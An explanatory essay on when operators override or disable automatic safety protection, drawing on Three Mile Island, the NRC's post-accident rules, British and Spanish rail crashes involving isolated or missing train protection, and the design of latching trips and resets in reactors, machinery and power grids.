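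The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, chaired by John Kemeny, estimated that the cladding had failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods. It cited an NRC study estimating that between zero and a few tons of fuel had melted, while an Argonne National Laboratory analysis found melting unlikely. The Commission expected the amount to remain uncertain until engineers could examine the core. When they inspected it with cameras and tools in the 1980s, they found that about half the core had melted. The containment building worked as intended, and only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, compared with more than ten million in the water inside the building.

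### Why the operators cut the flow

The plant had no gauge for the water level around the core. Operators judged it from the level in the pressuriser, the one part of the system that normally contains steam. This method works as long as the rest of the system is full of liquid. If a pipe breaks, the pressuriser level and the pressure fall together.

If the pressuriser leaks at the top, the pressure drops until water elsewhere in the system begins to boil. The steam takes up room and pushes water into the pressuriser, so the water level there rises even though the system is losing water.

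Operators had also learned never to let the pressuriser fill up, or "go solid". A system full of water has no cushion of steam, so a little extra water or heat can raise the pressure sharply and damage the pipes. Edward Frederick, the operator who cut the flow, later testified that the rising water level had convinced him that too much water was going in.

A light on the control panel supported this reading. It went out when the electric signal holding the relief valve open was switched off, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had closed. But the light showed only whether the signal was on, not the valve's position.

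More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the crew had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, another operator, said afterwards that he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. The alarm printer fell more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Some important indicators were on the back of the panel.

The crew still had signs of a leak. Under one procedure, a temperature of 200 °F (93 °C) in the relief valve's drain pipe counted as proof that the valve was open, and the pipe reached 285 °F (141 °C). But a valve there had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the crew was used to readings close to 200 °F, and the shift supervisor attributed the higher reading to leftover heat. Eleven minutes into the accident, an alarm signaled that water was collecting at the bottom of the containment building, but nobody connected it with the relief valve.

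### Davis-Besse and the question of blame

The President's Commission found that leaving injection on would have prevented core damage even with the valve stuck open. It listed cutting the flow among the operators' improper actions, but also called their training deficient and several plant procedures inadequate.

A very similar event had already happened on 24 September 1977 at Davis-Besse, a Babcock & Wilcox plant in Ohio, when a relief valve stuck open. The pressuriser level rose as the pressure fell, and the crew cut off injection. The reactor was at only 9 per cent power, so it produced much less decay heat, and the crew found the leak and closed it off after about 20 minutes.

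Mike Derivan was the shift supervisor that day. In his defence of the Three Mile Island crew, *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, he accepts that injection should have stayed on but argues that the error was the manufacturer's. The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, trained operators for leaks from the water-filled part of the system, where a rising level means that the water is coming back. Neither the company nor its simulator had the right response to a leak from the steam space. A trainee who let injection fill the pressuriser would fail the company's certification exam.

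His best evidence is a company memo from November 1977. An engineer had raised concerns about Davis-Besse, and a colleague replied that the crew had responded correctly, given its training. The colleague and the training department both assumed that pressure and level would move in the same direction during a leak. So the company's specialists held the mistaken belief 16 months before the accident.

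Others had understood the danger, but nobody told the plants. One Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that the same event at full power would quite possibly, perhaps probably, uncover the core. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large electricity producer, analysed the combination of rising water level and falling pressure. In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to respond wrongly.

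Derivan also suspects that the official investigators knew the manufacturer was at fault and kept quiet, partly because a lawsuit between the manufacturer and the plant's owner was coming. He offers no direct evidence, and the President's Commission did publish the missed warnings and the manufacturer's part in them. His argument about the operators is stronger. About a dozen of them, at two plants, did the same thing 18 months apart, which is hard to explain by individual carelessness.

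Training does not fully explain what followed, since the Davis-Besse crew had the same training and worked out the problem in 20 minutes. At Three Mile Island it took more than two hours. The suggestion to close the second valve may have come from a supervisor arriving for the next shift, but testimony on this conflicts.

Five licensed operators took part in the decision at Davis-Besse or accepted it without objecting. Derivan cites this to show that they were following their training. It also shows that a second opinion adds little when everyone has learned the same wrong rule, which engineers would call a common-cause failure in a protection system.

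### New conditions for stopping injection

The NRC's bulletin of 5 April 1979 told owners of Babcock & Wilcox plants to make sure that operators did not override automatic safety features. For injection, it replaced the operators' judgement with conditions they could check. Once low pressure has started high-pressure injection, it must keep running until one of these is true:

- Both low-pressure injection pumps are delivering more than 1,000 gallons a minute each, and the situation has been stable for 20 minutes.
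- High-pressure injection has run for 20 minutes, and the water in all the main coolant pipes is at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point at the current pressure.

The bulletin required operators to restart the pumps if the 50-degree margin disappeared after the pumps stopped. It also told owners to train operators not to rely on the pressuriser level alone.

The second condition works because water well below its boiling point cannot be turning to steam unseen. It would have kept the pumps on at Three Mile Island. The operators cut injection after only two and a half minutes. A minute and a half later, the pressure had fallen to 1,350 psi (93 bar), at which water boils at about 584 °F (307 °C), and the water leaving the core was at that temperature. The margin below boiling was still about zero an hour into the accident.

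Injection also cannot run indefinitely. Cold water shrinks the inner wall of the reactor vessel while the pressure stretches it, and a vessel made brittle by years of neutron exposure could crack. The NRC's *Bulletin 79-06A* (1979), for Westinghouse plants, therefore set the same conditions but also limited how long injection could run and how far the water could cool beyond the 50-degree margin.

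In April the NRC had also told operators to keep at least one main coolant pump running in each loop, because stopping the last pumps had led to the core damage. By July the manufacturers' calculations showed that, for some small leaks, running pumps push more water out of the hole and can leave the core uncovered for longer. *Bulletins 79-05C & 79-06C* (1979) reversed the instruction less than four months after it was issued. They required operators to stop all the pumps immediately if the reactor tripped and low pressure started injection, and owners to design a system that would do this automatically.

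The July bulletins required two licensed operators in the control room throughout operation. Owners had to write new guidelines for leaks and other faults, and retrain every licensed operator on them. By the end of 1980 the NRC had also told plants to show the actual position of relief valves and to install a meter showing how close the coolant was to boiling, so operators no longer had to work this out from steam tables during an accident.

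### The case against override

Three Mile Island is the standard example of why people should leave protection systems alone. The operators overrode the automatic safety system in the first five minutes, a stressful period in which NRC staff assumed that people fail far more often than automatic controls.

Too much injection would have filled the pressuriser and might have damaged valves or pipes, but too little destroyed the core. When one mistake is so much worse than the other, a crew that is unsure should leave the pumps running. The Three Mile Island crew had instead been taught to fear overfilling, the smaller danger.

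In a 1978 circular, the NRC had already called for each manual override to trigger an indication in the control room for every system it affects, and for no override to block any other safety signal. Such an indication helps when someone has forgotten an override or doesn't know about it, but Frederick knew that he had cut the injection and thought he was right.

Operators kept overriding protection after 1979. One of the NRC's *Information Notices*, from June 1992, is about operators intentionally bypassing the automatic start of protective equipment. Two years later, the agency's staff were reviewing a draft study of events in which people had bypassed or defeated emergency safety systems (Hodges, 1994, *Request for Review and Comments*).

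### The case for override

Automatic systems can also be wrong, sometimes for the same reason as the operators. Some Westinghouse plants started emergency injection only when the pressure and the pressuriser level were both low. Their designers had made the same assumption as Babcock & Wilcox's training department. In a leak like the one at Three Mile Island, the level would have been high and injection would not have started automatically. The NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 79-06A (Revision No. 1)* (1979) had owners put the level channels permanently into their tripped state, so that low pressure alone would start injection.

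At other times the safety system calls for the right action but the equipment fails. At Salem in 1983, operators shut down the reactor by hand when the breakers did not respond to the automatic signal. At Davis-Besse, on 9 June 1985, the main feedwater failed, and an operator trying to start the backup closed its valves by pressing the wrong buttons. The valves then would not reopen on command, and the backup pumps shut down because they were spinning too fast. Workers opened the valves by hand and got the pumps running, and water reached the steam generators again after about 12 minutes. The NRC's *Issue 122* traced the valve fault to switches that control the valve motors, and warned that roughly 16 other plants might have the same weakness.

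But Salem and the 1985 event are weak arguments for letting people override protection systems. In both, operators did what the protection system should have done. A plant can let operators start protective actions without letting them stop any. For example, a manual trip switch adds a way to shut down the reactor without removing the automatic ones.

The better argument comes from cases where a protective action would itself do harm. Pressurised-water reactors have accumulators, tanks of water under nitrogen pressure that empty automatically into the reactor system if its pressure falls far enough. Once the water is gone, the nitrogen can enter the core. This became a concern during the Three Mile Island accident, and operators needed to be able to shut off the tanks while the system was still under substantial pressure. The plant's technical specifications, the operating limits attached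 to its licence, prohibited this because nobody had foreseen the situation.

The NRC gave this example in 1982 when it proposed letting operators break licence conditions in an emergency. Until then its regulations allowed no departures, and plant owners were reluctant to do something their licence forbade, even when it was safer. Accidents can involve several failures at once, or develop in ways that the people who wrote the procedures did not imagine.

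The rule took effect in 1983 as 10 CFR 50.54(x). The current text in the eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations, allows a departure under these conditions:

- There is an emergency, and the action is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety".
- No action that complies with the licence and gives adequate or equivalent protection is immediately apparent.
- The action is reasonable, and at least a licensed senior operator approves it beforehand.

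Under the 1982 proposal, a plant had to telephone the NRC about a departure, if possible before acting, but did not need its approval. Requiring approval would have moved responsibility for safety from the plant to the regulator, possibly to an inspector unqualified to judge. The NRC would penalise a departure only if it was unreasonable in the circumstances. The commissioners admitted that they had given little guidance on which situations qualified, and asked for comments.

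One of them, Victor Gilinsky, wanted a senior operator to decide because ordinary operators were not trained or tested on the reasons behind the technical specifications. The NRC later interpreted the rule in a way that partly undercuts this. Under its draft *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008), the decision passes to more senior staff if they are available, and these staff need neither a senior operator's licence nor a senior operator's agreement.

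The rule would probably not have changed the operators' decision on injection at Three Mile Island, because they did not think they were departing from any requirement. It also depends on a crew recognising an emergency and knowing what it requires, which this crew failed to do. The injection criteria require less judgment, because a crew with the wrong idea of the accident can still read a temperature and a pressure and see that the pumps must stay on. But somebody has to work out the right conditions in advance, and the reversal on coolant pumps shows that even the regulator can get them wrong.

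Emergency procedures can set similar conditions for other overrides. The NRC's *IN 92-76* (November 1992), issued five months after the agency's notice about intentional bypassing, reported that some plants' procedures gave too little guidance on critical steps such as defeating an interlock that keeps a valve shut. Without that guidance, operators would have to improvise the bypass during an accident.

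American regulators still allow plants to depart from the rules in an emergency under Part 53, their newest licensing rules. Part 53 separates plants that depend on operators to limit an accident from plants that do not, and the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, as of July 2026, allow emergency departures at both. At plants that do not depend on operators, a reactor operator with a general licence can approve the departure.

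## When train protection is switched off or never fitted: Southall and Ladbroke Grove

The operators at Three Mile Island cut back a safety system that was already running. Railways more often lose protection before the emergency, because someone has bypassed or isolated the equipment and the train runs without it. Some trains were never fitted with it. Britain had a serious accident of each kind on the main line into London Paddington, about two years apart.

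### Southall

On 19 September 1997 a Great Western Trains express from Swansea to London passed a double yellow signal and then a single yellow at about 125 mph (200 km/h). Both are warnings to prepare to stop. The driver braked only when he saw the red signal beyond them, and a train at that speed needs about 2 km to stop. A freight train was crossing the line ahead, and the collision killed seven people and injured 139.

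The Automatic Warning System (AWS) would have sounded its horn at both yellows. Someone had switched it off that morning.

The public inquiry, under the barrister and engineer John Uff, traced the fault to the previous day. A high-speed train has a power car at each end, each with its own AWS, and a driver had reported trouble with one of the two systems. Depot staff tested it overnight, found nothing wrong and released the train. The likely cause was dirty contacts in the button that a driver presses to cancel the horn. If the button does not work, the system brakes the train at every warning, however alert the driver is.

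At Swansea the faulty power car was at the front for the return trip. The driver could not reset the AWS, so he isolated it. The Independent reported in the days after the crash that another driver took over at Cardiff, where the log book recorded the equipment as isolated.

Both drivers therefore knew about the faulty equipment, but nobody with the authority to change the train acted on the information. The train could have been turned round at Swansea so that the power car with working equipment led, though this would have caused a delay.

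The rules did not force anyone to accept the delay. British Railways had dealt with part of the problem 19 years earlier. From April 1978, trains equipped with AWS could not enter service with it isolated, according to a Ministry of Transport report on a 1980 accident at Portsmouth. The Southern Region had a partial exemption, which it phased out for some of its trains from 1979. Staff there sealed the isolating cock in its working position, and a driver who found the AWS isolated and the seal missing had to turn the cock back and report it.

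That rule covered trains entering service. At Southall the equipment failed while the train was already in service, and The Independent reported that the normal procedure was to continue to the destination and withdraw the train there. Uff criticised Great Western's maintenance. He also criticised Railtrack, which owned the track and set many of the rules, for having no rule that stopped an express from running normally without AWS.

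Great Western pleaded guilty to a safety offence in 1999 and paid a fine of £1.5 million. The criminal proceedings delayed the inquiry's hearings until that September, so Uff had not yet reported when the Ladbroke Grove crash happened.

### Why the better system was off

The Southall express also carried Automatic Train Protection (ATP), whose braking the driver cannot cancel. ATP would have stopped the train before the red signal, but it was switched off too.

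British Rail had begun trials of ATP on the Great Western and Chiltern routes after a series of accidents in the late 1980s. The Great Western equipment was unreliable at first, and driver training fell behind. Drivers with no ATP training, or whose training had lapsed, could not use it. Since the system was still officially a trial, trains could run with it off. Uff held the company responsible for failing to manage the project so that ATP was used.

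Staffing made this worse, because a second person in the cab might well have noticed two yellow signals. Unnamed industry sources told The Independent that ATP was supposed to come fully into use once the unions accepted a single driver on trains faster than 110 mph. If that is right, second drivers were withdrawn before the system meant to replace them was fully in use. Lew Adams, leader of the drivers' union Aslef, said after the crash that the union might have to reconsider the second driver where there was no ATP.

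After Southall, Great Western put its ATP into routine use.

### Ladbroke Grove

On 5 October 1999, a Thames Trains local service left Paddington in the morning rush hour and passed signal SN109 at red at about 41 mph (66 km/h). The track beyond led it into the path of a Great Western express. The trains collided almost head-on at a combined speed of about 130 mph (210 km/h), and the fire that followed killed some people who had survived the impact. Both drivers and 29 passengers died, and about 400 people were injured.

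The Thames train at Ladbroke Grove had no ATP. It had AWS, which worked, but the driver had cancelled its warnings. People sometimes mistakenly describe the accident as another case of isolated protection, probably because the two crashes happened so close together on the same line.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, thought the driver, Michael Hodder, had probably believed that he had a signal to proceed, and did not put the accident down to carelessness. Hodder had joined the industry in February and qualified less than two weeks before the crash. Low sun was shining on the signals, and bridges and overhead electrical equipment hid parts of signal SN109 from approaching trains.

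Drivers had passed signal SN109 at red eight times in the previous six years. The trade magazine Railway Gazette interpreted the report as tracing the root cause to the track and signalling layout that British Rail adopted when it rebuilt the approaches to Paddington between 1989 and 1992.

The signallers had roughly half a minute between the alarm and the collision. Drivers who passed a red signal usually stopped soon afterwards on their own, and the signallers at first expected this one to do the same.

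### What the express's ATP could have done

The oncoming express carried ATP, but whether it was working made almost no difference. The express had green signals and was within its speed limit, so ATP had nothing to correct. ATP cannot detect another train that has strayed onto the same track.

The ATP could have helped only if a signal ahead of the express had gone back to red early enough for it to pick up the change. Even then, ten seconds of braking at 0.7 m/s² would have taken only 7 m/s, or about 16 mph, off the closing speed of 130 mph.

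ATP on the Thames train would have braked it before SN109. The cheaper Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) would probably also have prevented the collision. A train passing the signal at 41 mph would stop within about 140 metres at the braking rate used in designing TPWS, and the collision happened several hundred metres past the signal. Parliament had received the regulations requiring TPWS that summer, but installation had barely begun.

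### The decision not to fit ATP

In 1998 Thames Trains considered fitting ATP to its trains and decided against it after a cost-benefit study by consultants.

Since the Court of Appeal decided *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, the "reasonably practicable" test in British safety law has required companies to adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. To compare cost with risk, railways put a money value on preventing a death. In the late 1990s that was roughly £1 million, or about £3 million where one accident could kill many people.

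An invented example shows how such a study works. Suppose it costs £8 million to fit a company's trains, and the crash that the equipment would prevent would kill 30 people, so that preventing it is worth around £100 million once injuries and damage are included. If the company must spend up to three times the expected benefit, it has to fit the equipment when the chance of such a crash over the life of the trains is above:

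8 ÷ (3 × 100) ≈ 2.7 per cent

The result therefore depends mostly on the estimated likelihood of a rare event, which national averages would make look unlikely. Trains in Britain passed red signals many thousands of times between 1989 and 1999, and about seven of those incidents led to fatal collisions, or roughly one in a thousand. At that rate, the eight incidents at SN109 had a combined chance of less than 1 per cent of causing any fatal collision, let alone one with 31 deaths.

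But at Paddington, a train that ran past a signal could end up in the path of expresses coming the other way, which is not true of the average signal. A study based on the Paddington layout could therefore have reached a very different figure from one based on the national record, even with the same prices and value for a life.

Cullen criticised Thames Trains for how it trained Hodder but called its decision not to fit ATP reasonable, Railway Gazette reported. The company had followed national policy. The inquiry into the 1988 Clapham Junction accident had recommended ATP across the network. In 1994 British Rail and Railtrack estimated that this would cost about £14 million for each death prevented, several times what the industry normally accepted, and the government agreed not to go ahead. By 1998 the industry was developing TPWS, which was expected to provide much of the benefit for far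 less money.

Mitchell (2001), writing on the World Socialist Web Site, called Cullen's report damning evidence that the train companies had consistently put profit before public safety since privatisation. The charge is only partly fair on ATP, because British Rail, which was publicly owned, had made the main calculation against it. British Rail had also designed the layout at Paddington. The charge fits driver training better, since Thames Trains admitted safety offences connected with it in 2004 and paid a £2 million fine. Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, later paid £4 million for failures that included the signals.

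Earlier accidents gave the critics a stronger argument. On 8 August 1996 a passenger train ran past a red signal at Watford and stopped 203 metres beyond it, in the path of an empty train. One person died and 69 were injured. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), then the railway safety regulator, had "no doubt" that ATP on both track and trains would have avoided the collision. The train had overrun the signal's normal safety margin of about 180 metres by only some 20 metres. HSE also blamed the way a signalling standard had been applied to a nearby speed restriction, and correcting that would have cost much less than ATP.

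The condition "both track and trains" also mattered at Ladbroke Grove. Great Western's route already had the track equipment, so Thames Trains would have had to pay mainly to equip its own trains, which should have made the case for ATP stronger there than for the country as a whole. But the benefit was also limited, because TPWS was only a few years away and would then have prevented many of the same accidents.

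### The joint inquiry and the wait for ETCS

Uff and Cullen also held a joint inquiry into train protection, which reported in March 2001. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Rail inquiry*, a summary for insurers, says the inquiry pointed out weaknesses in TPWS but concluded that the installation phase due to finish in 2003 should continue. The main weakness was that TPWS had a limited effect on fast trains.

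The inquiry wanted the European Train Control System (ETCS) on trains running above 100 mph by around 2010. It accepted that the safety benefits alone would not justify the cost. One reason for going ahead was that European law was going to require ETCS on major routes anyway. Another was that the public would not tolerate another such crash.

The rail industry's own programme team replied in 2002 that the simplest version of ETCS, the only one likely to be ready by 2010, would reduce the number of trains that busy lines could carry. Some passengers would then travel by road, where the risk of death is much higher. The industry had an interest in avoiding the cost, but the argument is sound. Its strength depends on how many passengers would have switched to cars, which was hard to estimate.

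Britain's railways met the deadline for TPWS but missed the one for ETCS by a wide margin. TPWS began as a stopgap and is still in use more than twenty years later. ETCS was introduced in 2011 on the Cambrian line in Wales, a lightly used route that served as a trial, and in 2018 on the central section of Thameslink in London. In 2025 London's Moorgate branch became the first commuter line in the country to run on ETCS without trackside signals. Work is still under way on the southern end of the East Coast Main Line, the first long-distance route to be converted.

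### Santiago de Compostela

Spain's high-speed line from Ourense to Santiago de Compostela opened in December 2011 with ETCS. The new onboard ETCS equipment on the trains between Madrid and Ferrol failed repeatedly and caused delays. In June 2012 the operator, Renfe, asked to run these trains with ETCS disconnected, and the infrastructure company, Adif, agreed. The trains then relied on ASFA, an older Spanish system that, as installed there, would brake a train that passed a red signal or exceeded 200 km/h.

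On 24 July 2013 one of these trains approached an 80 km/h curve just outside Santiago. The driver, Francisco Garzón, was on the phone with the train's conductor and lost track of where he was. The train entered the curve at 179 km/h and derailed, killing about 80 people. ASFA did not intervene because the train was below 200 km/h and had a clear signal.

It is less certain that ETCS would have prevented the accident, because the line's ETCS ended about 4 km before the curve. The original plans extended it to Santiago, but Adif shortened it. The disconnection is to blame only if ETCS would have acted before the train left the area it covered.

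It would at least have asked the driver to confirm the change to the older system 4 km before the curve, which is 72 seconds away at 200 km/h. Slowing from 200 to 80 km/h at 0.7 m/s² takes about 1.9 km, so a driver who reacted within half a minute could still have entered the curve at the right speed. But the message would have come while the driver was on the telephone, and drivers can confirm such messages out of habit, as British drivers did with AWS.

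An ASFA transmitter that checked speed before the curve would have been much more reliable. Adif installed this speed check within weeks of the accident, using equipment that had already been available. In July 2024 a Spanish court convicted Garzón and Adif's former safety director of causing the deaths through negligence and sentenced each to two and a half years in prison. The court faulted the director for relying on the driver's attention alone to prevent an accident at the curve.

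### Running without protection today

Stopping every train whose protection fails would strand passengers between stations and block the line for other trains, so the rules allow a train with failed protection to move under restrictions.

In Britain a train may not start the day from a depot with AWS or TPWS isolated. If the equipment fails on the way, the driver has to stop and tell the signaller. Each operator must plan in advance where the train will come out of service and how it will run until then, for example at lower speed or with a second qualified person in the cab. The decision therefore no longer depends on whether the staff on duty are willing to cause a delay, as it did when the Southall train was allowed to run to London.

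ETCS has a defined isolation mode, in which the on-board computer is physically disconnected from the brakes. The display must show this clearly to the driver. The computer no longer protects the train, so the country's older system has to take over if the train and the track have one. On a line with no trackside signals, an isolated train can proceed only on the signaller's instructions.

American rules for Positive Train Control (PTC) also let a train continue at reduced speed after an equipment failure, while the crew reports it. Railways must send the Federal Railroad Administration regular counts of three kinds of event:

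- initialisation failures, when PTC does not start properly before a trip
- cut-outs, when someone disables it during a trip
- malfunctions, when it stops working correctly by itself.

Railways also report how many trains ran under PTC, so the regulator can calculate rates and compare companies. Counting cut-outs separately is useful because a rise in them can show that crews are losing patience with the equipment. British figures separate the causes less clearly, because the assumed failure rate of TPWS combines equipment faults with wrong resets and isolations.

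Installing new train protection can mean temporarily switching off the existing protection. On 4 February 2018 the freight railway CSX had switched off the signals near Cayce, South Carolina, to install positive train control (PTC), and a dispatcher was directing trains instead. A freight crew left a switch set for a siding. An Amtrak passenger train turned into the siding and hit the parked freight train, killing two of the Amtrak crew. Working signals would have warned the driver that the switch was wrong.

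### How unreliable protection loses its users

At Southall and Santiago, staff disconnected equipment that kept stopping or delaying trains. The benefit was immediate and visible, since the train ran on time. Disconnecting the equipment also slightly raised the chance of an accident, but nearly every journey still ended safely. After a few hundred safe trips without protection, the practice looked harmless to everyone involved.

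An extra safety feature can therefore reduce safety if it also causes spurious brake applications. The table compares two imaginary systems, assuming that a train is equally likely to need protection whether or not its system is isolated.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations it stops when switched on | 99.9% | 98% |
| Trips on which crews isolate it | 5% | 0.5% |
| Dangerous situations it stops overall | 94.9% | 97.5% |

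When both systems are switched on, System A fails a twentieth as often as System B. In practice it misses about twice as many dangerous situations as B, because its spurious interventions lead crews to switch it off ten times as often. The assumption in the table also favours A, because a crew that isolates protection in a hurry is probably more likely than average to make another mistake on the same trip.

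On 7 March 2015, a steam-hauled excursion train passed a temporary speed restriction near Wootton Bassett, in south-west England. The driver did not acknowledge the AWS warning in time, and the brakes came on. The rules required him to stop and speak to the signaller. Instead, after the train had slowed by only about 8 mph, the crew turned a valve that cancelled the braking and prevented AWS or TPWS from applying the brakes again. Minutes later the train passed a red signal and stopped across a junction that an express had cleared 44 seconds earlier, but nobody was hurt.

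In this case, the equipment had correctly applied the brakes. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch found that a crew could disable it with one valve, which was within their reach and out of the signaller's sight. Network Rail suspended the operator from its tracks for several weeks, and a court later fined the company £200,000 and gave the driver a suspended prison sentence.

The sealed cock of the 1970s would have made such an act easier to detect afterwards, because the seal would be broken, but it would not have stopped this crew in time. An automatic message to the signaller whenever anyone isolates the equipment could do so, as long as the signaller then stops the train. A lower speed limit on isolated trains also helps. It takes away much of the time that isolation saves, which gives the operator a strong reason to repair the equipment, and it shortens the braking distance. A train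 travelling at 100 km/h needs about 40 per cent of the distance to stop that it needs at 160 km/h.

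## Resetting a tripped system and who may restart it

The crew near Wootton Bassett cancelled a correct brake application while their train was still moving. Most protection systems make this harder because a trip stays in effect until someone resets it.

### Why trips latch

A protective action often removes the signal that triggered it. If the thermostat on a hot-water tank sticks on, the thermal cut-out disconnects the heater and the water cools. If the cut-out then reconnected by itself, the faulty thermostat would overheat the water again, and the cycle could go on for months. The household would still have hot water, so nobody would look for the fault, and the cut-out would wear out. A cut-out that latches stays off until someone resets it, so the household is left with cold water and calls a repairer.

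Reactors have the same problem on a shorter timescale, because the neutron flux drops below its setpoint soon after the rods start to move. In the boiling-water reactors proposed for Texas, each of the four logic divisions latches its own trip, which engineers call a seal-in. According to the *STP 3 & 4 Final Safety Analysis Report*, a signal has to last only long enough to set the seal-ins, and the scram then runs to completion regardless of later measurements. The scram signal stays on until the channels have returned to normal and an operator resets it by hand.

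One of the Texas trips would have made a reset impossible. The reactor trips if pressure is low in the line that charges the rod drives, and a scram itself lowers that pressure. The pressure stays low until the scram valves close, and they cannot close until an operator resets the trip. The designers therefore added a bypass for this one trip, for use only when the reactor is shut down or refuelling. Operators must remove the bypass before they can withdraw the rods, so they cannot start the reactor without that protection.

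### Running to completion

The American standard IEEE 603 requires a protective action, once started, to continue until it is complete. Only a deliberate act by an operator may then return the system to normal. The rule also covers older plants, because IEEE 603's predecessor, IEEE 279, already included it in 1971. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* applied it to manual trips, so an operator who presses the trip button and then reconsiders cannot stop the rods halfway.

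Guidance from the NRC (2007) tells reviewers to look for seal-ins in a plant's logic diagrams. A seal-in may wait until the system has confirmed that the command is valid, as long as the trip still meets its response time. This lets designers filter out momentary electrical spikes. The guidance also says that when a computer restarts after losing power, it should not move valves or breakers out of the state they took when the power failed. Any later change is up to the operator, except in response to a genuine safety signal.

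The rule caused some confusion at first. *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* (Heil, 1986) recounts that engineers voting on the 1980 edition of IEEE 603 asked whether it prohibited a safety system from stopping by itself. This matters for equipment such as the emergency pumps in many boiling-water reactors, which stop when the vessel is full and start again when the water level falls. The committee changed the text to distinguish more clearly between stopping equipment and ending the system's protection. The 1991 edition lets equipment cycle automatically once the initial protective action is complete, so a pump may stop while the system continues to keep the core covered.

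Letting a protective action run to completion can also conflict with protecting the equipment that performs it. A pump motor normally has trips that stop it before it burns out. The NRC's *Issue 110* explains that an emergency signal disables all but a few essential trips, because losing a pump is better than losing the core. It also raises a concern about how crews reset emergency equipment that has tripped. During the 1985 loss of feedwater at Davis-Besse, staff had to leave the control room to reset the backup pumps.

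### Resets that moved equipment

A reset should allow a restart without causing one. If a worker is reaching into a stopped machine to clear a jam and a colleague who cannot see him resets the emergency stop, a reset that started the machine could kill him. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops, therefore says that a reset must only permit a restart. *5.2.2 Manual reset function*, a clause from a related machine-safety standard, covers stops triggered by guards and light curtains. It requires a separate hand-operated device for the reset, which may work only when all the safety functions are operating.

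Some American reactors did not follow this principle. On 7 November 1979 the owner of the North Anna plant in Virginia reported that resetting the emergency cooling signal had moved ventilation dampers (flaps in air ducts) back to their normal positions. The owner and the plant's designer then found similar faults in circuits that respond to high pressure in the containment. The table gives examples from the NRC's *Bulletin 80-06* (1980).

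| Equipment | Effect of a reset |
|---|---|
| Dampers that isolate the control room's ventilation | They opened |
| Filter dampers in the area with safety equipment | Air bypassed the filters |
| Cooling fans in the containment | They restarted |
| Exhaust valves from the condenser to the containment, closed during an accident | They could reopen after a radiation alarm |
| Pumps that spray water inside the containment | They failed to start if the reset came within about three minutes of the signal |

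Most of these faults undid a protective action that had already happened. With the spray pumps, however, an early reset cancelled an action whose timer was still running. A crew could easily have done this, since operators have to reset the emergency signals during an accident to regain control of individual pumps and valves.

The owners of Surry Unit 1 and Beaver Valley found similar circuits. The engineering firm Stone & Webster had designed both plants and North Anna, so this was a common-cause failure that originated in the design. The firm and North Anna's owner prepared changes to keep all the affected equipment in its emergency state after a reset.

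The NRC ordered every operating plant to check all its emergency systems, because its earlier instructions had each covered only some of them. It had found that simplified logic diagrams did not always match the wiring. Owners had to check the detailed circuit drawings, then test the installed equipment, and report under oath within 90 days. One utility identified 11 systems that might change position on a reset, according to an NRC record. The NRC did not always require a modification, and in one case it accepted the owner's reasons for leaving the dampers on containment fan coolers as they were.

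### When breakers reclose by themselves

Grid operators often do what the reactor standards forbid. When a relay trips an overhead line, an automatic recloser commonly switches it back on in less than a second without asking anyone. This works because roughly four out of five faults on overhead lines are brief. Lightning may start an arc across an insulator, for example, and the arc dies when the breakers cut off the current. The air then needs a moment to stop conducting. An old American rule of thumb gives the minimum wait in cycles of a 60 Hz grid:

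wait = 10.5 + V/34.5

Here V is the line's voltage in kilovolts. For a 345 kV line, the wait is 20.5 cycles, or about 0.34 seconds.

If the fault is still there when a line automatically recloses, the relay trips the line again. High-voltage lines usually get one attempt, while reclosers on local lines may try three times before locking open, after which a person must reset them. Each failed attempt sends another short-circuit current through the equipment, and near a power station it can push generators further out of step.

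A fault inside a transformer or on a busbar (the heavy conductor that joins a substation's lines) normally operates a lockout relay. The relay opens all the breakers around the faulty equipment and keeps them from closing until someone resets it by hand. Staff usually inspect the equipment before resetting the relay. For a transformer, they may test the oil for gases that an internal arc produces.

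A simple comparison explains the difference. Let p be the chance that the fault has gone, B the benefit of restoring the equipment at once, and C the harm from energising a fault again. Reclosing is worthwhile when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

If there is a 0.8 probability that a fault on an overhead line has cleared, reclosing the breaker is worthwhile as long as the harm from reclosing onto a remaining fault is less than four times the benefit of restoring power. Burnt insulation inside a transformer does not repair itself, so the probability is much lower there. If it is 0.05, the benefit would have to be more than 19 times the harm, but a second arc could destroy the transformer, and a replacement can take two years or more to arrive.

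The grid can apply this rule without a person because the relay that tripped indicates what kind of equipment is faulty, so engineers can wire a transformer's differential relay to the lockout in advance. Utilities also switch off reclosing while crews work on a live line, and some do so in dry, windy weather, when a second spark could start a wildfire.

### Trains that start again after a red signal

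When TPWS brakes a train, the driver presses a button to acknowledge this, and the brakes stay on for about a minute before the driver can release them. The rules require a call to the signaller before the train moves, but the equipment does not check that the call has taken place.

British train drivers have sometimes passed a red signal, felt the brakes go on, reset the system and driven on, which the industry calls "reset and continue". On the original cab panel, the same light flashed whether the train had passed a red signal, gone too fast over a sensor, or braked because the driver was slow to cancel an AWS warning. A driver who had not noticed the red signal could therefore easily assume a harmless cause, especially after several false activations.

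If the train moves off again, the danger is greater than before it stopped, because it has already passed the transmitters at the signal. If it stopped 100 metres past the signal and the overlap is 180 metres, accelerating at 0.5 m/s² takes it through the remaining 80 metres in about 18 seconds. That gives the signaller little time to notice and make an emergency call. Newer panels have a separate indication for a signal passed at danger, with a spoken instruction to contact the signaller. This removes the ambiguity but still relies on the driver to obey.

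The London Underground's tripcocks had the same weakness. In fog at Kilburn in December 1984, a tripcock stopped a train at a red signal. The driver reset it, drove on and was killed when his train hit the back of another. Underground trains later got a device that limits their speed for several minutes after a trip, so a driver who carries on too soon can only do so slowly.

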